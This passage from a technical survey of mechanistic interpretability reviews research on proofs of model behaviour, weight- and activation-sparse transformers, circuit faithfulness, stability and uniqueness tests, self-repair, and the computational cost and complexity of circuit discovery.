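|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (tries every input) | 140 trillion | 1.1 billion | 99.9% |
| The separate paths through the model | 34 million | 16,000 | 95.3% |
| The account of attention and copying as well | 2 million | 8,000 | 70.2% |

Unexplained dimensions are the numbers one would still need to describe the model if the proof's assumptions held. A short proof therefore requires more understanding, but guarantees less because that understanding is only approximate. Among proofs of similar length, guarantees were tighter for models that fitted the simplified account of attention more closely. The guarantees also depended on the prover's skill. Without one algebraic trick for bounding sums, the guarantee in the last row would be 34.9 per cent.

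*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) presents such proofs as a way to grade any mechanistic explanation on both accuracy and simplicity. The main obstacle is that small errors compound. Suppose an explanation approximates each of four matrices to within 10 per cent. The errors may mostly cancel when the model multiplies the matrices, but unless the proof can show why, it has to allow for a combined error of 46 per cent. With 100 matrices, the worst case would be almost 14,000 times the true value.

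Gross and colleagues ran into this problem in their one-layer model. The matrix that determines attention is very close to a simple pattern, but when they approximated its factors separately, the worst-case error was so large that the proof gave no useful guarantee. They also found no short proof for the copying step. They suspect that real networks often have no short explanation for why such errors don't build up.

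### A debugger for a Shakespeare model

One group of researchers moved from arithmetic to text, using a language model with only 216,000 parameters, four layers and a residual stream 64 numbers wide. The model was trained on Shakespeare's works to predict one character at a time.

They trained sparse autoencoders on the model's embeddings and on the residual stream after every layer. With about 10 features active per character, the reconstruction at any one layer raised the prediction error by less than 0.05. Their prototype "debugger" draws a circuit for any prompt. At each layer, it removes features as long as the predictions stay close enough to the original. It fills in the missing values from points in the training text where the remaining features were similarly active. In one example, this left a circuit of 20 features, compared with 59 when the tool set the removed features to zero.

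In the circuit the model used to complete "pleading", a group of features that mostly indicated words ending in "ing" also matched "unknit" and "phoenix". From this, the researchers correctly predicted that the model would misspell both words with "ing".

The debugger works on any prompt but explains only one at a time. It also resets the activations between layers, so errors can't accumulate as they would if the features replaced the whole model. The features are not always simple. One indicates the word "my" when it is strongly active, but at half that strength it also responds to words that start with "t" or contain "h".

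### Forcing most weights to zero

In November 2025, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI tried to make the model itself simpler. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, they trained models on Python code with nearly all their weights set to zero. A neuron with only a few connections can't spread a concept over many channels, the individual numbers in the residual stream. Another reason for the approach, Leo Gao writes in *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, is that it guarantees a model without interference weights.

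After each training step, the researchers keep the largest weights in every matrix and set the others to zero. The share they keep usually falls over the first half of training, to about one weight in 1,000 in the sparsest models. They also set about three quarters of the activations to zero. They leave dense a table that adjusts the next-token scores using only the current token, because it is easy to understand and the other weights then don't have to store common token pairs.

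To measure interpretability, Gao and colleagues wrote 20 tasks that each require a choice between two completions, then searched for the smallest circuit that could do each one. Each node, such as a neuron or a channel that a layer reads, gets a switch $m_i$ that is either 1 or 0:

$$x_i \;\to\; m_i\, x_i + (1 - m_i)\,\bar{x}_i$$

where $x_i$ is the node's activation and $\bar{x}_i$ is its average over the training text. An optimiser chooses the switches to minimise

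$$L_{\text{task}} + \lambda \sum_i m_i$$

where $\lambda$ sets the penalty for each node. The circuit normally has to reach a task loss of 0.15, which corresponds to giving the right answer a probability of about 86 per cent. Its size is the number of nonzero weights, or edges, between the remaining nodes.

Circuits in a sparse model were about 16 times smaller than circuits with the same task loss in a dense model that predicted code equally well. Removing a circuit from the sparse model severely damaged the model's performance on the task, so the circuits were necessary as well as sufficient.

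The researchers then worked out three circuits by hand, which took about a day each. They chose tasks that looked simple. The clearest circuit closes a Python string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it, and has 12 nodes and 9 edges:

1. In the first MLP layer, one neuron is positive for both kinds of opening quote. Another is positive for a double quote and negative for a single one.
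2. A later attention head uses the first neuron's output as its key, so the final token attends to the opening quote. The head uses the other neuron's output as its value, so it copies the type of quote and raises the score of the matching one.

The circuit uses 9 of the 41 edges connected to the two neurons and the head's key and value channels. Some of its nodes also respond to other things in ordinary code. The account of how the model performs this task is therefore nearly complete, but it doesn't fully describe what the parts involved do.

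Another circuit determines whether to close a list with one bracket or two. One head averages an "open bracket" signal over all the tokens so far, and a later head checks whether the average is high enough for two. This suggests that long nested lists can fool the model, because extra tokens lower the average. Two open brackets among 10 tokens give an average of 0.2, but among 40 tokens they give 0.05, less than one open bracket among 10. As predicted, the full model often failed to close long nested lists properly. Unmatched brackets in a comment before the list caused the opposite mistake, so the model used two closing brackets where one was correct.

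This second circuit is less isolated from the rest of the model. Its six channels have 283 edges, and parts the researchers left out of their simplified description have another 1,217. The researchers doubt that anyone could trace the circuit without first choosing the task.

### The price of sparsity

With the total number of weights fixed, a sparser model has smaller circuits but predicts text less well. Widening a model while keeping the same number of nonzero weights made its circuits smaller and its predictions better. Among equally capable models, wider ones have smaller circuits. But Gao and colleagues could not keep models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. The November 2026 survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* still describes this as a challenge.

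Sparse models also need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as dense models of similar capability. This is partly because scattered nonzero weights don't suit the chip units that multiply dense blocks of numbers. On an Nvidia H100, those units can do about 989 trillion operations per second, while the rest of the chip can do only about 60 trillion. Gao and colleagues expect that sparse models will never match the efficiency of dense ones, so training a leading model this way would be infeasible.

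### When a small circuit misleads

The search for the smallest circuit can find one that the model doesn't use. Drori (2026) trained similar models on simple stories in *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, and mostly reproduced the finding that sparse models have smaller circuits. Drori then ran the search on a nonsense task, where the right continuation was "is" after a male name and "when" after a female one. The search found a circuit of about 30 nodes with over 95 per cent accuracy. The circuit for the real task of choosing "he" or "she" had about 10 nodes.

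Some circuits also worked differently from the full model. In one circuit, a head spread its attention evenly over the prompt, but in the full model it focused on the name.

The clearest failure involved prompts such as "when Leo was at the store, Mia urged", where the pronoun should match the first name. The search used only prompts that paired a male name with a female one, so a circuit could also succeed by choosing the pronoun that didn't match the second name. When both names had the same gender, the full model was right 81 per cent of the time, so it could not have been relying on that shortcut. But many of the 77 successful searches produced circuits that almost always failed on these same-gender prompts.

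Drori concludes that the search method is flawed, but that sparse training may not be. Most of these experiments set removed nodes to zero, whereas Gao and colleagues replaced them with their average values and also checked their three hand-drawn circuits by activation patching. Using averages may give more faithful circuits, but Drori needed about 100 nodes for the pronoun-matching task with that method.

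### Explaining single weights and neurons

Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, avoided choosing tasks by studying individual weights over ordinary text. They removed one weight at a time from the MLP layers and had a language model write a short rule for where this changed the predictions. A rule might be "the current token is 'import' or 'from'". They then restored the weight only where the rule applied and calculated

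$$\text{recovery} = 1 - \frac{L_{\text{rule}} - L_{\text{original}}}{L_{\text{removed}} - L_{\text{original}}}$$

where each $L$ is a prediction error. If removing the weight raises the error from 2.3000 to 2.3010, and restoring it under the rule brings the error down to 2.3002, recovery is 0.8. A rule passed if its recovery was at least 0.75, restoring the weight everywhere else recovered no more than 0.25, and the rule applied to at most half of the text.

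On new text, 15 per cent of the sampled nonzero weights in OpenAI's sparse model and 9.6 per cent in Drori's reliably passed the test, compared with 1.5 and 0.4 per cent in two dense models. Sparse training therefore makes weights much easier to describe, but most nonzero weights still lack a verified description. A rule describes when a weight matters, but not what it computes. Since the rules refer only to nearby tokens, the test could miss weights that respond to meaning or distant context.

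Other researchers limit the number of active neurons instead of the number of weights. In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) trained a five-layer model on children's stories and allowed only 8 of the 8,192 neurons in each MLP layer to be active for each token. A judge using written descriptions of the neurons was right 87 per cent of the time about whether a neuron would fire, compared with 61 per cent for a dense model with the same prediction error. Guessing would score 50 per cent. For 14 of 15 test prompts, a circuit of at most 50 neurons kept at least 95 per cent of the predicted word's probability, and the median circuit had 12 neurons. The circuits contain no attention heads, so they don't explain how information moves between words.

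Because the researchers know which neurons perform the model's computation, they can use the model to test other tools. They trained a transcoder and a sparse autoencoder on one MLP layer, giving each the correct total number of features and the correct number of active features. The average cosine similarity between a neuron's output vector and the closest learned feature was 0.71 for the transcoder and 0.47 for the autoencoder. Even with the correct feature counts, the transcoder recovered the neurons only approximately.

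Korznikov and colleagues also trained a dense layer of 1,024 neurons to imitate the sparse one. Each dense neuron mixed contributions from about 150 sparse neurons, often on unrelated subjects. Superposition predicts this mixing, but the researchers had imposed the compression, so it remains unclear whether ordinary training produces the same kind of mixing.

### From sparse models to ordinary ones

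Some evidence suggests that sparse and dense models share mechanisms. The long lists that caused errors in OpenAI's sparse model also caused errors in dense models of similar capability. A circuit found in the sparse model therefore correctly predicted how dense models would fail, though different mechanisms could cause the same mistake.

Gao and colleagues trained a sparse model alongside an existing dense one, with "bridges" that translate activations between the two before every attention and MLP layer. Training rewarded accurate translations and also required mixed runs, which start in one model and finish in the other, to match the dense model's predictions. They then changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated the change into the dense model, which became much more likely to close a double-quoted string with a single quote. A similar edit for ending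 a line of code with a colon had a weaker effect. These two hand-picked cases suggest that the dense model represents the same information, but not that it computes that information in the same way.

A cheaper option is to make an existing model sparse. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*, which did this for attention, leaves open whether sparsity from the start of training would produce different circuits. Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, rewrote all 48 attention and MLP matrices of GPT-2 small as products of two sparse matrices:

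$$W \approx AB$$

Together, $A$ and $B$ have about a third as many nonzero weights as the originals. The model's prediction error was 3.90 at first, and further training of the remaining weights reduced it to 3.44. A model trained to be sparse from the start had about the same error, 3.45, but was trained on more than 100 times as much text. The retrained model's circuits were about as small as that model's on two tasks and worked better on two others. But the further training was meant to improve text prediction, not to preserve GPT-2's mechanisms, so a circuit in the retrained model may not exist in GPT-2.

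Gao and colleagues hope to build sparse models as capable as GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, and look in them for patterns that also appear in dense models. They acknowledge that more capable models may perform complex tasks in ways that have no simple description.

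## Tests of whether a circuit is stable, specific and unique

A map assigns functions to parts, so it is useful only if the assignments are stable. "Part of the addition circuit" is a poor description of a head that belongs to that circuit on one prompt but not on the next, or that belongs just as much to the circuits for every other task. A map that shows only one circuit for addition is incomplete if a different circuit explains addition equally well.

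### The same components for every task

In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) looked for the first two problems in five models from the Gemma 2, Llama 3.2 and Qwen3 families, each with 2 to 4 billion parameters. The six tasks were two-digit addition, true-or-false logic, indirect object identification, questions about the colours of objects, and an easy and a hard set of science exam questions.

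For each task, they scored every head and MLP layer on 1,000 prompts, once with the integrated-gradients version of edge attribution patching and once with RelP. The top-scoring 10 per cent of components formed the circuit for that prompt, $C_i$. The task's circuit $S$ contained every component that appeared in at least half of the prompt circuits. Their measure of stability is the average share of a prompt's circuit that belongs to the task's circuit:

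$$\text{reuse} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{|S \cap C_i|}{|C_i|}$$

Suppose three prompts have the circuits {a, b, c, d}, {a, b, c, e} and {a, b, f, g}. Components a, b and c each appear in at least half of them, so they form the task's circuit. This circuit covers three quarters of the first two circuits and half of the third, which gives an average reuse of 67 per cent.

To measure specificity, Li and Subramani set a circuit's outputs to zero and recorded how far accuracy fell. The "specificity gap" is the fall from removing a task's own circuit minus the average fall from removing the other five tasks' circuits. They repeated everything with individual MLP neurons as the units:

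| | Heads and MLP layers | Neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Median reuse, integrated gradients | 88.6% | 3.9% |
| Median reuse, RelP | 78.4% | 4.5% |
| Specificity gap, integrated gradients | 0.7 points | 29.4 points |
| Specificity gap, RelP | 5.4 points | 26.8 points |

Circuits of whole components are stable but hardly specific, because removing another task's circuit hurts performance on a task about as much as removing the task's own circuit. Circuits of neurons are more specific, since removing one mostly hurts its own task, but they are less stable, since few of the neurons that matter on one prompt matter on most of the others. Replacing activations with averages instead of zeros gave similar results.

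The composition of the circuits partly explains this lack of specificity. In the two Gemma models, more than 93 per cent of the components that integrated gradients selected were MLP layers. A prompt's circuit there has 24 components and the model has only 26 MLP layers, so two circuits made entirely of MLP layers would have to share at least 22. Removing nearly every MLP layer would also disable almost any ability. But the gap was close to zero in the Llama models too, under both search methods, even though heads made up more than half of most circuits there.

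The search method affected the circuit more than the task did. On a scale from 0 (nothing in common) to 1 (identical), the two methods' circuits for the same task overlapped by only 0.23, while integrated gradients' circuits for two different tasks overlapped by 0.56. Li and Subramani also compared removing each circuit with removing random sets of the same size. Removing the circuit reduced accuracy more, by an average of 56 per cent of the model's normal accuracy under integrated gradients but only 11 per cent under RelP.

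Addition was a partial exception. Removing only the components that the addition circuit didn't share with another task's circuit reduced accuracy on addition by 95 per cent, compared with 25 per cent on the other tasks. The study covers no models above 4 billion parameters and no tasks that require several steps or long answers.

### Statistical tests of published circuits

Those circuits came from automatic searches, so one might expect circuits that researchers worked out by hand to do better. Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, tested four of these, along with two that the Tracr compiler had built into a model's weights. They wrote down what an ideal circuit should achieve as three statistical tests:

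- **Equivalence.** On a random prompt, the circuit should be as likely to outperform the full model as the reverse.
- **Independence.** Once the circuit is gone, the remaining model's score on a prompt should be statistically unrelated to the full model's score.
- **Minimality.** No connection should be unnecessary. To find out how little an unnecessary connection matters, the researchers added random paths to the circuit and measured the effect of removing a connection from them. Each real connection had to matter more than at least 90 per cent of these.

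| | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two compiled circuits | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Induction | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Python documentation | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| Indirect object | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Greater-than | Fail | Fail | Fail |

The compiled circuits show that a correct circuit can pass the tests. Only the two circuits from GPT-2 small failed every test; the induction and documentation circuits came from toy transformers. Some of the failures were due to unnecessary parts. Shi and colleagues could remove about half of the greater-than circuit's connections, and about a fifth of the indirect-object circuit's, with little effect on how well either circuit matched the model.

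These tests are demanding, and the circuits that failed them were still far better than chance. Both GPT-2 circuits matched the full model more closely than random circuits containing 90 per cent of the model's connections did.

Shi and colleagues also found a problem with the usual test of whether a circuit is necessary. In the two GPT-2 tasks, replacing all the model's signals with those from a corrupted prompt did less harm than replacing only the circuit's signals. If damage measured importance, the whole model would be less important than one of its parts. This didn't happen when they set the signals to zero instead, so a circuit's apparent importance can depend on what researchers replace its signals with.

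### When other parts compensate

Ablation can also mislead because the rest of the model can compensate for the removed component. An early example of this self-repair came from the indirect-object circuit, where backup name movers take over when researchers switch off the main ones.

McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found that later layers compensate for an ablated layer in a 7-billion-parameter model from the Chinchilla family. They used prompts that call for a fact, such as the sport that Honus Wagner played, and measured each layer's importance in two ways: its direct contribution to the score of the model's answer, and the fall in that score when they replaced the layer's output with its output on a different prompt. Without compensation, the fall should be at least as large as the direct contribution, because an ablation also deprives later layers of information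 they may need, but for most prompts and layers it was smaller.

The researchers traced the difference to later layers. In one example, when they ablated attention layer 18, attention layer 20 contributed much more to the answer than usual. They named this the hydra effect, after the monster that grows new heads. Some late MLP layers that normally lower the leading answer's score also lowered it less. The model was trained without dropout, a technique that switches off random parts of a network during training, so the compensation did not come from training with missing parts.

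Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, extended the finding to single heads on ordinary text, in several families of models. They define

$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{score} - \Delta\text{direct effect}$$

where both changes concern the score of the correct next token. If a head directly contributes 0.5 to that score, and ablating it lowers the score by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3.

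Some of this repair involves no backup component at all. Layer normalisation divides the final vector by a number $S$ that grows with the vector's length. Ablating a head usually shortens the vector, so the divisor falls to a smaller value $S'$ and everything that remains counts for more. For a head with no later components to compensate for it, the change is

$$\Delta\text{score} = \Big(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\Big)\,\text{score} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\text{direct effect}$$

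Suppose the original score is 15, the head contributed 0.5, and $S/S'$ is 1.02. Removing the head then changes the score by 0.30 − 0.51 = −0.21. The 2 per cent change in the divisor offsets more than half of the effect of removing the head. Rushing and Nanda estimate that this mechanism could account for about 30 per cent of self-repair.

Researchers can't simply correct for the effect, because it varies greatly from token to token. Rushing and Nanda found cases where it restored little of the head's contribution and others where the model did better without the head. A small drop after an ablation is therefore weak evidence that a part does nothing. A search that removes parts one at a time could discard a head that normally contributes much to the output, and keep one that became important only because the first had been removed.

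### Two circuits that barely overlap

Self-repair means that a model can do a task in a different way after damage. In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) make the stronger claim that an undamaged model already contains many different circuits for the same task. Most of their experiments use GPT-2 small.

They started from a search method that gives each connection $e$ an adjustable number $l_e$. A sigmoid function $\sigma$ turns this into a value between 0 and 1 that indicates how likely the search is to keep the connection. Training rewards circuits that do the task with few connections and whose removal disables the rest of the model. After finding one circuit, with the set of connections $R$, the researchers search again with an extra penalty:

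$$L_{\text{overlap}} = \frac{1}{|E|} \sum_{e \in R} \sigma(l_e)$$

where $|E|$ is the number of connections in the model. Keeping a connection from the first circuit now has a cost, which pushes the second search elsewhere. On the indirect-object task, this produced two circuits:

| | Circuit A | Circuit B |
|---|---|---|
| Connections | 1,158 | 1,289 |
| Accuracy with everything else set to zero | 100% | 100% |
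| Accuracy of the rest of the model without it | 46.2% | 45.8% |

The circuits share 96 of the 2,351 connections in either, an overlap of 4.1 per cent. Two random sets of these sizes would share about 46. Chen and colleagues found similar pairs for eight other benchmarks, with overlaps of 5 to 11 per cent.

The two circuits overlap much more in the components they include than in the connections between them. Each circuit includes roughly 70 per cent of the components, and the overlap is 64 per cent. Because the circuits differ mainly in their connections, the result is a bigger problem for a wiring diagram than for a list of the heads and layers involved.

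The penalty is meant to make the circuits differ, but they also differ without it. Two searches from different random starting points found circuits that overlapped by 18.5 per cent. Across 20 such searches, only 20 connections appeared in every circuit, and with the penalty only 11 did. Other search methods were unstable too. When Chen and colleagues changed only the order in which ACDC visited the heads within each layer, the circuits it found shared 174 of the 608 connections that appeared in at least one of them.

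The few connections that keep recurring might be an essential core. The researchers searched within the 11 and found a circuit of three connections: from the input to the first MLP layer, from there to the value input of head 10.7, and from that head to the output. With everything else set to zero, this circuit chose the right name 86.7 per cent of the time. Removing any one of the three connections from the full model left its accuracy at 99.8 per cent or higher, but removing any two cut it to about 31 per cent, which is worse than guessing.

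### Working alone and working in the model

Chen and colleagues argue that their circuits are not backups because they are present and active while the model runs normally, but every connection in a transformer carries some signal during normal operation. The 100 per cent scores come from runs in which about 96 per cent of connections carried zeros. They show that a circuit can do the task in those conditions, but they don't establish that the intact model relies on it.

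Based on the researchers' figures, the two circuits don't appear to act as independent mechanisms in the full model. Removing circuit A leaves 1,193 of circuit B's 1,289 connections in place, yet accuracy falls to about chance. Either B depends heavily on the 96 shared connections, or it works only when the rest of the model is switched off.

The three-connection circuit is an even clearer warning, because it may get the right answer from a head that mostly works against that answer in the full model. That head, 10.7, is the copy suppression head that McDougall and colleagues studied. In the intact model, it lowers the score of the name it attends to. The circuit includes nothing that would direct the head's attention, so the head probably spreads it evenly. In "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", "John" appears twice, so even attention would suppress "John" about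 twice as much as "Mary". That difference is enough to pass the test, which counts an answer as right whenever "Mary" scores higher than "John", whatever the model would predict first.

An easy test can also produce alternative circuits. Chen and colleagues could not find an accurate circuit for the whole task once they banned all three connections, but they could after splitting the prompts by the order of the names. Within each group, the right answer is always in the same position, so a circuit could succeed without detecting which name is repeated. Circuits in Drori's sparse models similarly matched pronouns by a shortcut that the models themselves didn't use.

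### The counting argument

Chen and colleagues also argue mathematically that competing circuits should be common. They assume that each connection adds a fixed amount to the model's scores on each prompt, so that a circuit's effect is the sum of its connections' effects. If there are more possible circuits than distinguishable effects, some circuits must have nearly the same effect. This is certain when

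$$\binom{E}{s} > \Big(\Big\lceil \frac{2sB}{\delta} \Big\rceil + 1\Big)^{D}$$

The left side is the number of ways to choose $s$ connections from $E$. On the right, $B$ is the largest effect one connection can have on a score, $\delta$ is the difference that counts as negligible, and $D$ is the number of scores across all prompts. A stricter version of the condition guarantees that two of the matching circuits have little overlap.

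The proof counts one connection for each head and MLP layer, which makes 156 in GPT-2 small. There are about $6 \times 10^{45}$ ways to choose 78 of them. Suppose the test uses one score per prompt and can distinguish 100 values of it. With 22 prompts there are only $10^{44}$ possible results, so some circuits must produce the same result. With 23 prompts there are $10^{46}$, and a match is no longer guaranteed. Counting every connection between components would raise the number of prompts at which this happens, but the example shows why a larger and more varied test tends to leave fewer rival circuits.

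The proof also assumes that the two circuits reproduce the full model's answers. Counting shows only that they affect the scores in nearly the same way. The experiments are therefore better evidence than the theorem for the claim that several circuits can pass the same test.

### Thousands of explanations for one small network

Researchers may agree on a circuit but disagree about what it computes. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) studied whether the field's usual criteria can single out one explanation, using networks small enough to check a huge number of candidates.

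The network in their main example has two hidden layers of three neurons each and computes "exclusive or", which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. One algorithm for this checks that at least one input is true and that they are not both true. Another checks separately whether only the first input is true and whether only the second is, and returns true if either check succeeds. The two algorithms always give the same answer but use different intermediate steps.

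The researchers first looked for circuits and then interpreted them. They found 85 circuits that did the task perfectly, each with an average of 535.8 valid ways to read its neurons as logic gates, or about 45,500 explanations in all. They then started with two candidate algorithms and looked for places in the network that matched their steps. A match counted only if changing the neurons assigned to a step changed the output exactly as changing that step would. Both algorithms had perfect matches, 159 in total.

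As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 under the first approach and from 8 to 3,700 under the second. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number, at least up to four gates.

This last result bears on how far the findings apply to language models. "Exclusive or" has only four possible inputs, apart from a little added noise, so the data rule out very few explanations. A language model has to use the same parts for a vast range of text, which should rule out many more, but it also has vastly more parts. Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that their networks are toys, and argue that anyone who expects the problem to disappear in larger models should show why. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, they found 3,209 valid circuits in the last few layers alone.

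### Finer units, stricter tests and distributed mechanisms

If whole components are too coarse, circuits can be built from smaller units. Neurons are more specific than components but less stable, and much the same seems to be true of features from sparse autoencoders. Li and Subramani tested these features in Gemma 2 2B, where average reuse was 17.3 per cent for features and 9.4 per cent for neurons, compared with over 90 per cent for components on every task. The features were about as specific as neurons, and their circuits had about a tenth as many units.

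In the indirect-object task, removing the 256 features that recurred across prompts left accuracy at 100 per cent, but removing each prompt's own most important features made the right name far less probable. Li and Subramani conclude that the shared features represent the sentence template, while the features that select the name change with the prompt. A description of this mechanism would need a rule for which features take part on which prompt, because a fixed list of parts leaves out how the name is selected.

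Stricter tests can also reduce the number of rival circuits. Chen and colleagues used another search method, edge pruning, to compare circuits that only had to choose between the two names with circuits that had to match the model's probabilities for every token. Under the stricter requirement, the lowest overlap between any two runs rose from 6.4 to 34 per cent. They attribute the increase to connections that preserve the output in general and have little to do with the task. But a complete map has to explain the whole output, so the stricter requirement is more relevant to it. Even then, some circuits differ in most of their connections.

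Méloux and colleagues suggest requiring an explanation to account for all of a network's internal states and to justify whatever it leaves out. Bushnaq and colleagues use a similar principle in their adversarial ablations, which require the chosen pieces to give the right output however the others are ablated. Either requirement would count against a circuit that works only when the rest of the model is inactive.

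Another response is to stop expecting a single explanation. Méloux and colleagues note that physicists use both the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics, which describe the world differently but make the same predictions. If the aim is to predict or control a model, any explanation that lets researchers do so reliably may be good enough. But two circuits that give the same outputs on a task's prompts can imply different effects of switching off a particular head, and a researcher who needs to predict that effect has to know which circuit describes the intact model.

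Chen and colleagues regard each circuit as one of many valid ways to do the task, and they attribute the model's behaviour to competing, partly redundant mechanisms. Li and Subramani suggest that models may also reuse general-purpose mechanisms across tasks, which would make the shared components worth studying in their own right. Seventeen components of Llama 3.2 3B belonged to the circuits for all six tasks. Fourteen were MLP layers and three were attention heads, one of which mostly attended to the start of the text.

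If many mechanisms do compete, a full account of a task has to cover far more than one circuit. Chen and colleagues used the overlap penalty to find 20 indirect-object circuits, which average about 930 connections each. Together the circuits contain 7,382 different connections, nearly a quarter of all those in GPT-2 small, and the twentieth search was still adding new ones.

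## Computing cost and theoretical limits

Mapping a whole model means finding its parts, describing each one and checking how they interact. The work of describing parts grows in proportion to their number. The number of pairs grows with the square of the number of parts, and the number of possible combinations doubles with each part added.

### Parts, pairs and combinations

These are the totals for GPT-2 small and Kimi K3, counting each of Kimi K3's mixture-of-experts layers as one MLP layer:

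| | GPT-2 small | Kimi K3 | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention heads | 144 | 8,928 | 62 times |
| Neurons | 36,864 | 254 million | 6,900 times |
| Pairs of heads in different layers | 9,504 | 39 million | 4,100 times |
| Pairs of neurons in different layers | 623 million | 32 quadrillion | 51 million times |
| Combinations of heads and MLP layers | about $10^{47}$ | about $10^{2716}$ | |

Writing one description per head would take 62 times as long for Kimi K3, which is tedious but possible. Scoring every pair of neurons is harder. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* scored pairs on one consumer graphics card, and at the same speed per pair, Kimi K3 would take about five years. A thousand such cards could finish in two days, but storing a two-byte score for each pair would take 64 petabytes.

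Methods that learn connections from data can have the same growth rate. *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (2026) introduces one called CircuitLasso, with a cost proportional to

$$\frac{L(L-1)}{2}\, d^2$$

where $L$ is the number of locations in the model and $d$ is the width of each. This is simply the number of pairs. For the 12 MLP layers of GPT-2 small, each 3,072 neurons wide, it gives the 623 million in the table.

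Testing every combination of components is infeasible. Each component can be on or off, so $n$ components have $2^n$ combinations. A computer that tested a billion per second would need about $3 \times 10^{30}$ years for the 156 heads and MLP layers of GPT-2 small. Testing only small groups is feasible, since the 156 components form 12,090 pairs and 620,620 triples. But if any one of four heads is enough for a task, removing up to three of them changes nothing, so tests of pairs and triples will miss all four.

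### Which questions about circuits are intractable

An algorithm can sometimes avoid trying every combination. In *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025) studied when this is possible for circuits in networks made only of MLP layers, treating each neuron as a part. They call a circuit "sufficient" if it still gives the same output as the full network after every neuron outside the circuit is turned off.

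Computer scientists call a problem tractable if an algorithm can solve it in a number of steps that grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. A problem is NP-hard if a fast algorithm for it would also give fast algorithms for a large family of problems known to be difficult. Nearly all computer scientists believe that no such algorithm exists, and calling a problem "intractable" here assumes they are right.

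| Question | On given inputs | On all possible inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Is there a sufficient circuit with at most $k$ neurons? | Intractable | Intractable, and harder |
| Can removing at most $k$ neurons change the output? | Intractable | Intractable |
| Can patching at most $k$ neurons produce a chosen output? | Intractable | Intractable |
| Do some $k$ neurons include at least one from every sufficient circuit? | Intractable | Intractable |
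| How many sufficient circuits are there? | Intractable | Intractable |
| Does the output survive the removal of any $k$ neurons from a chosen set? | Intractable, unless the set is small | Intractable |
| What is one sufficient circuit, and one neuron it cannot do without? | Tractable | Unknown |
| Which neurons respond to one set of inputs but not to another? | Tractable | Unknown |

Finding a small sufficient circuit is hard, even in a shallow network. Without the size requirement the problem is trivial, because the whole network is a sufficient circuit.

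Finding a circuit that works on all inputs is harder because even checking a candidate is difficult. Checking a circuit on one input takes a single run, but checking it on all inputs requires searching for an input on which it fails, and repeating that search for every candidate. Adolfi and colleagues suggest that this difference in difficulty partly explains why circuits can look faithful on a test set and fail on other inputs.

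They also ruled out five kinds of efficient approximation to the smallest circuit. For example, no efficient algorithm can guarantee a circuit with at most a fixed number of neurons more than the smallest, or get arbitrarily close to the smallest size given more computing time. Allowing the algorithm to fail on a small share of cases doesn't help. The same results hold for finding the smallest set of neurons to remove or patch. These results don't rule out every weaker guarantee, such as a circuit at most twice the smallest size.

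Two of the tractable cases are useful in practice. Checking whether an output stays the same when neurons from a chosen set are removed takes at most $2^h$ runs per input, where $h$ is the size of the set. The same calculation for the 26 heads of the indirect-object circuit gives about 67 million runs, which takes a lot of compute but is feasible. For 60 heads, it gives more than a billion billion runs.

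The other case is a circuit that works and contains at least one neuron known to be essential, which Adolfi and colleagues call "quasi-minimal". Such a circuit is easy to find. If neurons are removed in a fixed order until the output changes, the neurons present just before the change form the circuit, and the next one removed is essential to it. Repeatedly halving the range finds a point where the output changes among 36,864 neurons in 16 tests. The circuit may still contain thousands of neurons that do nothing.

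Adolfi and colleagues argue that ACDC, which also removes parts one at a time, is well suited to finding quasi-minimal circuits but unlikely to find minimal ones in general. This would be consistent with tests by Shi and colleagues, who could remove about half the connections of a published circuit with little effect.

### What worst-case hardness implies

The theorems rule out any efficient algorithm that succeeds on every possible network. Trained networks are a small and unusual subset, and they may be easier. Boolean satisfiability is the standard example of an intractable problem, yet modern solvers routinely handle big industrial instances. Adolfi and colleagues prove that several of their single-input questions can be efficiently translated into satisfiability problems, so researchers could try those solvers on circuits.

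Adolfi and colleagues accept that trained networks could have structure that makes circuits easier to find, but they think the evidence so far suggests otherwise, because existing search methods often return circuits that are unfaithful or too large. That evidence is indirect, since a poor search method can also fail on a network whose circuits are easy to find.

The theorems also require a circuit to reproduce the output exactly, while interpretability researchers usually accept a close match. They apply to neuron-level circuits in transformers, because transformers contain MLP layers, but not directly to circuits of whole attention heads. A complete map also doesn't need the smallest circuit for every task. The results therefore don't prove that a map is impossible, but they do mean that faster chips or more capable AI researchers won't produce a method guaranteed to find the smallest circuit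 in any network.

### The price of finding features

Training a sparse autoencoder or transcoder involves no search over combinations, so its cost is much easier to predict. Ameisen and colleagues estimate the computation needed to train cross-layer transcoders for two of Google's Gemma 2 models:

| | Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|
| Features | 2 million | 5 million |
| Training tokens | 1 billion | 3 billion |
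| Arithmetic operations | $3.8 \times 10^{20}$ | $6.9 \times 10^{21}$ |
| Time on one Nvidia H100 | 210 hours | 3,844 hours |

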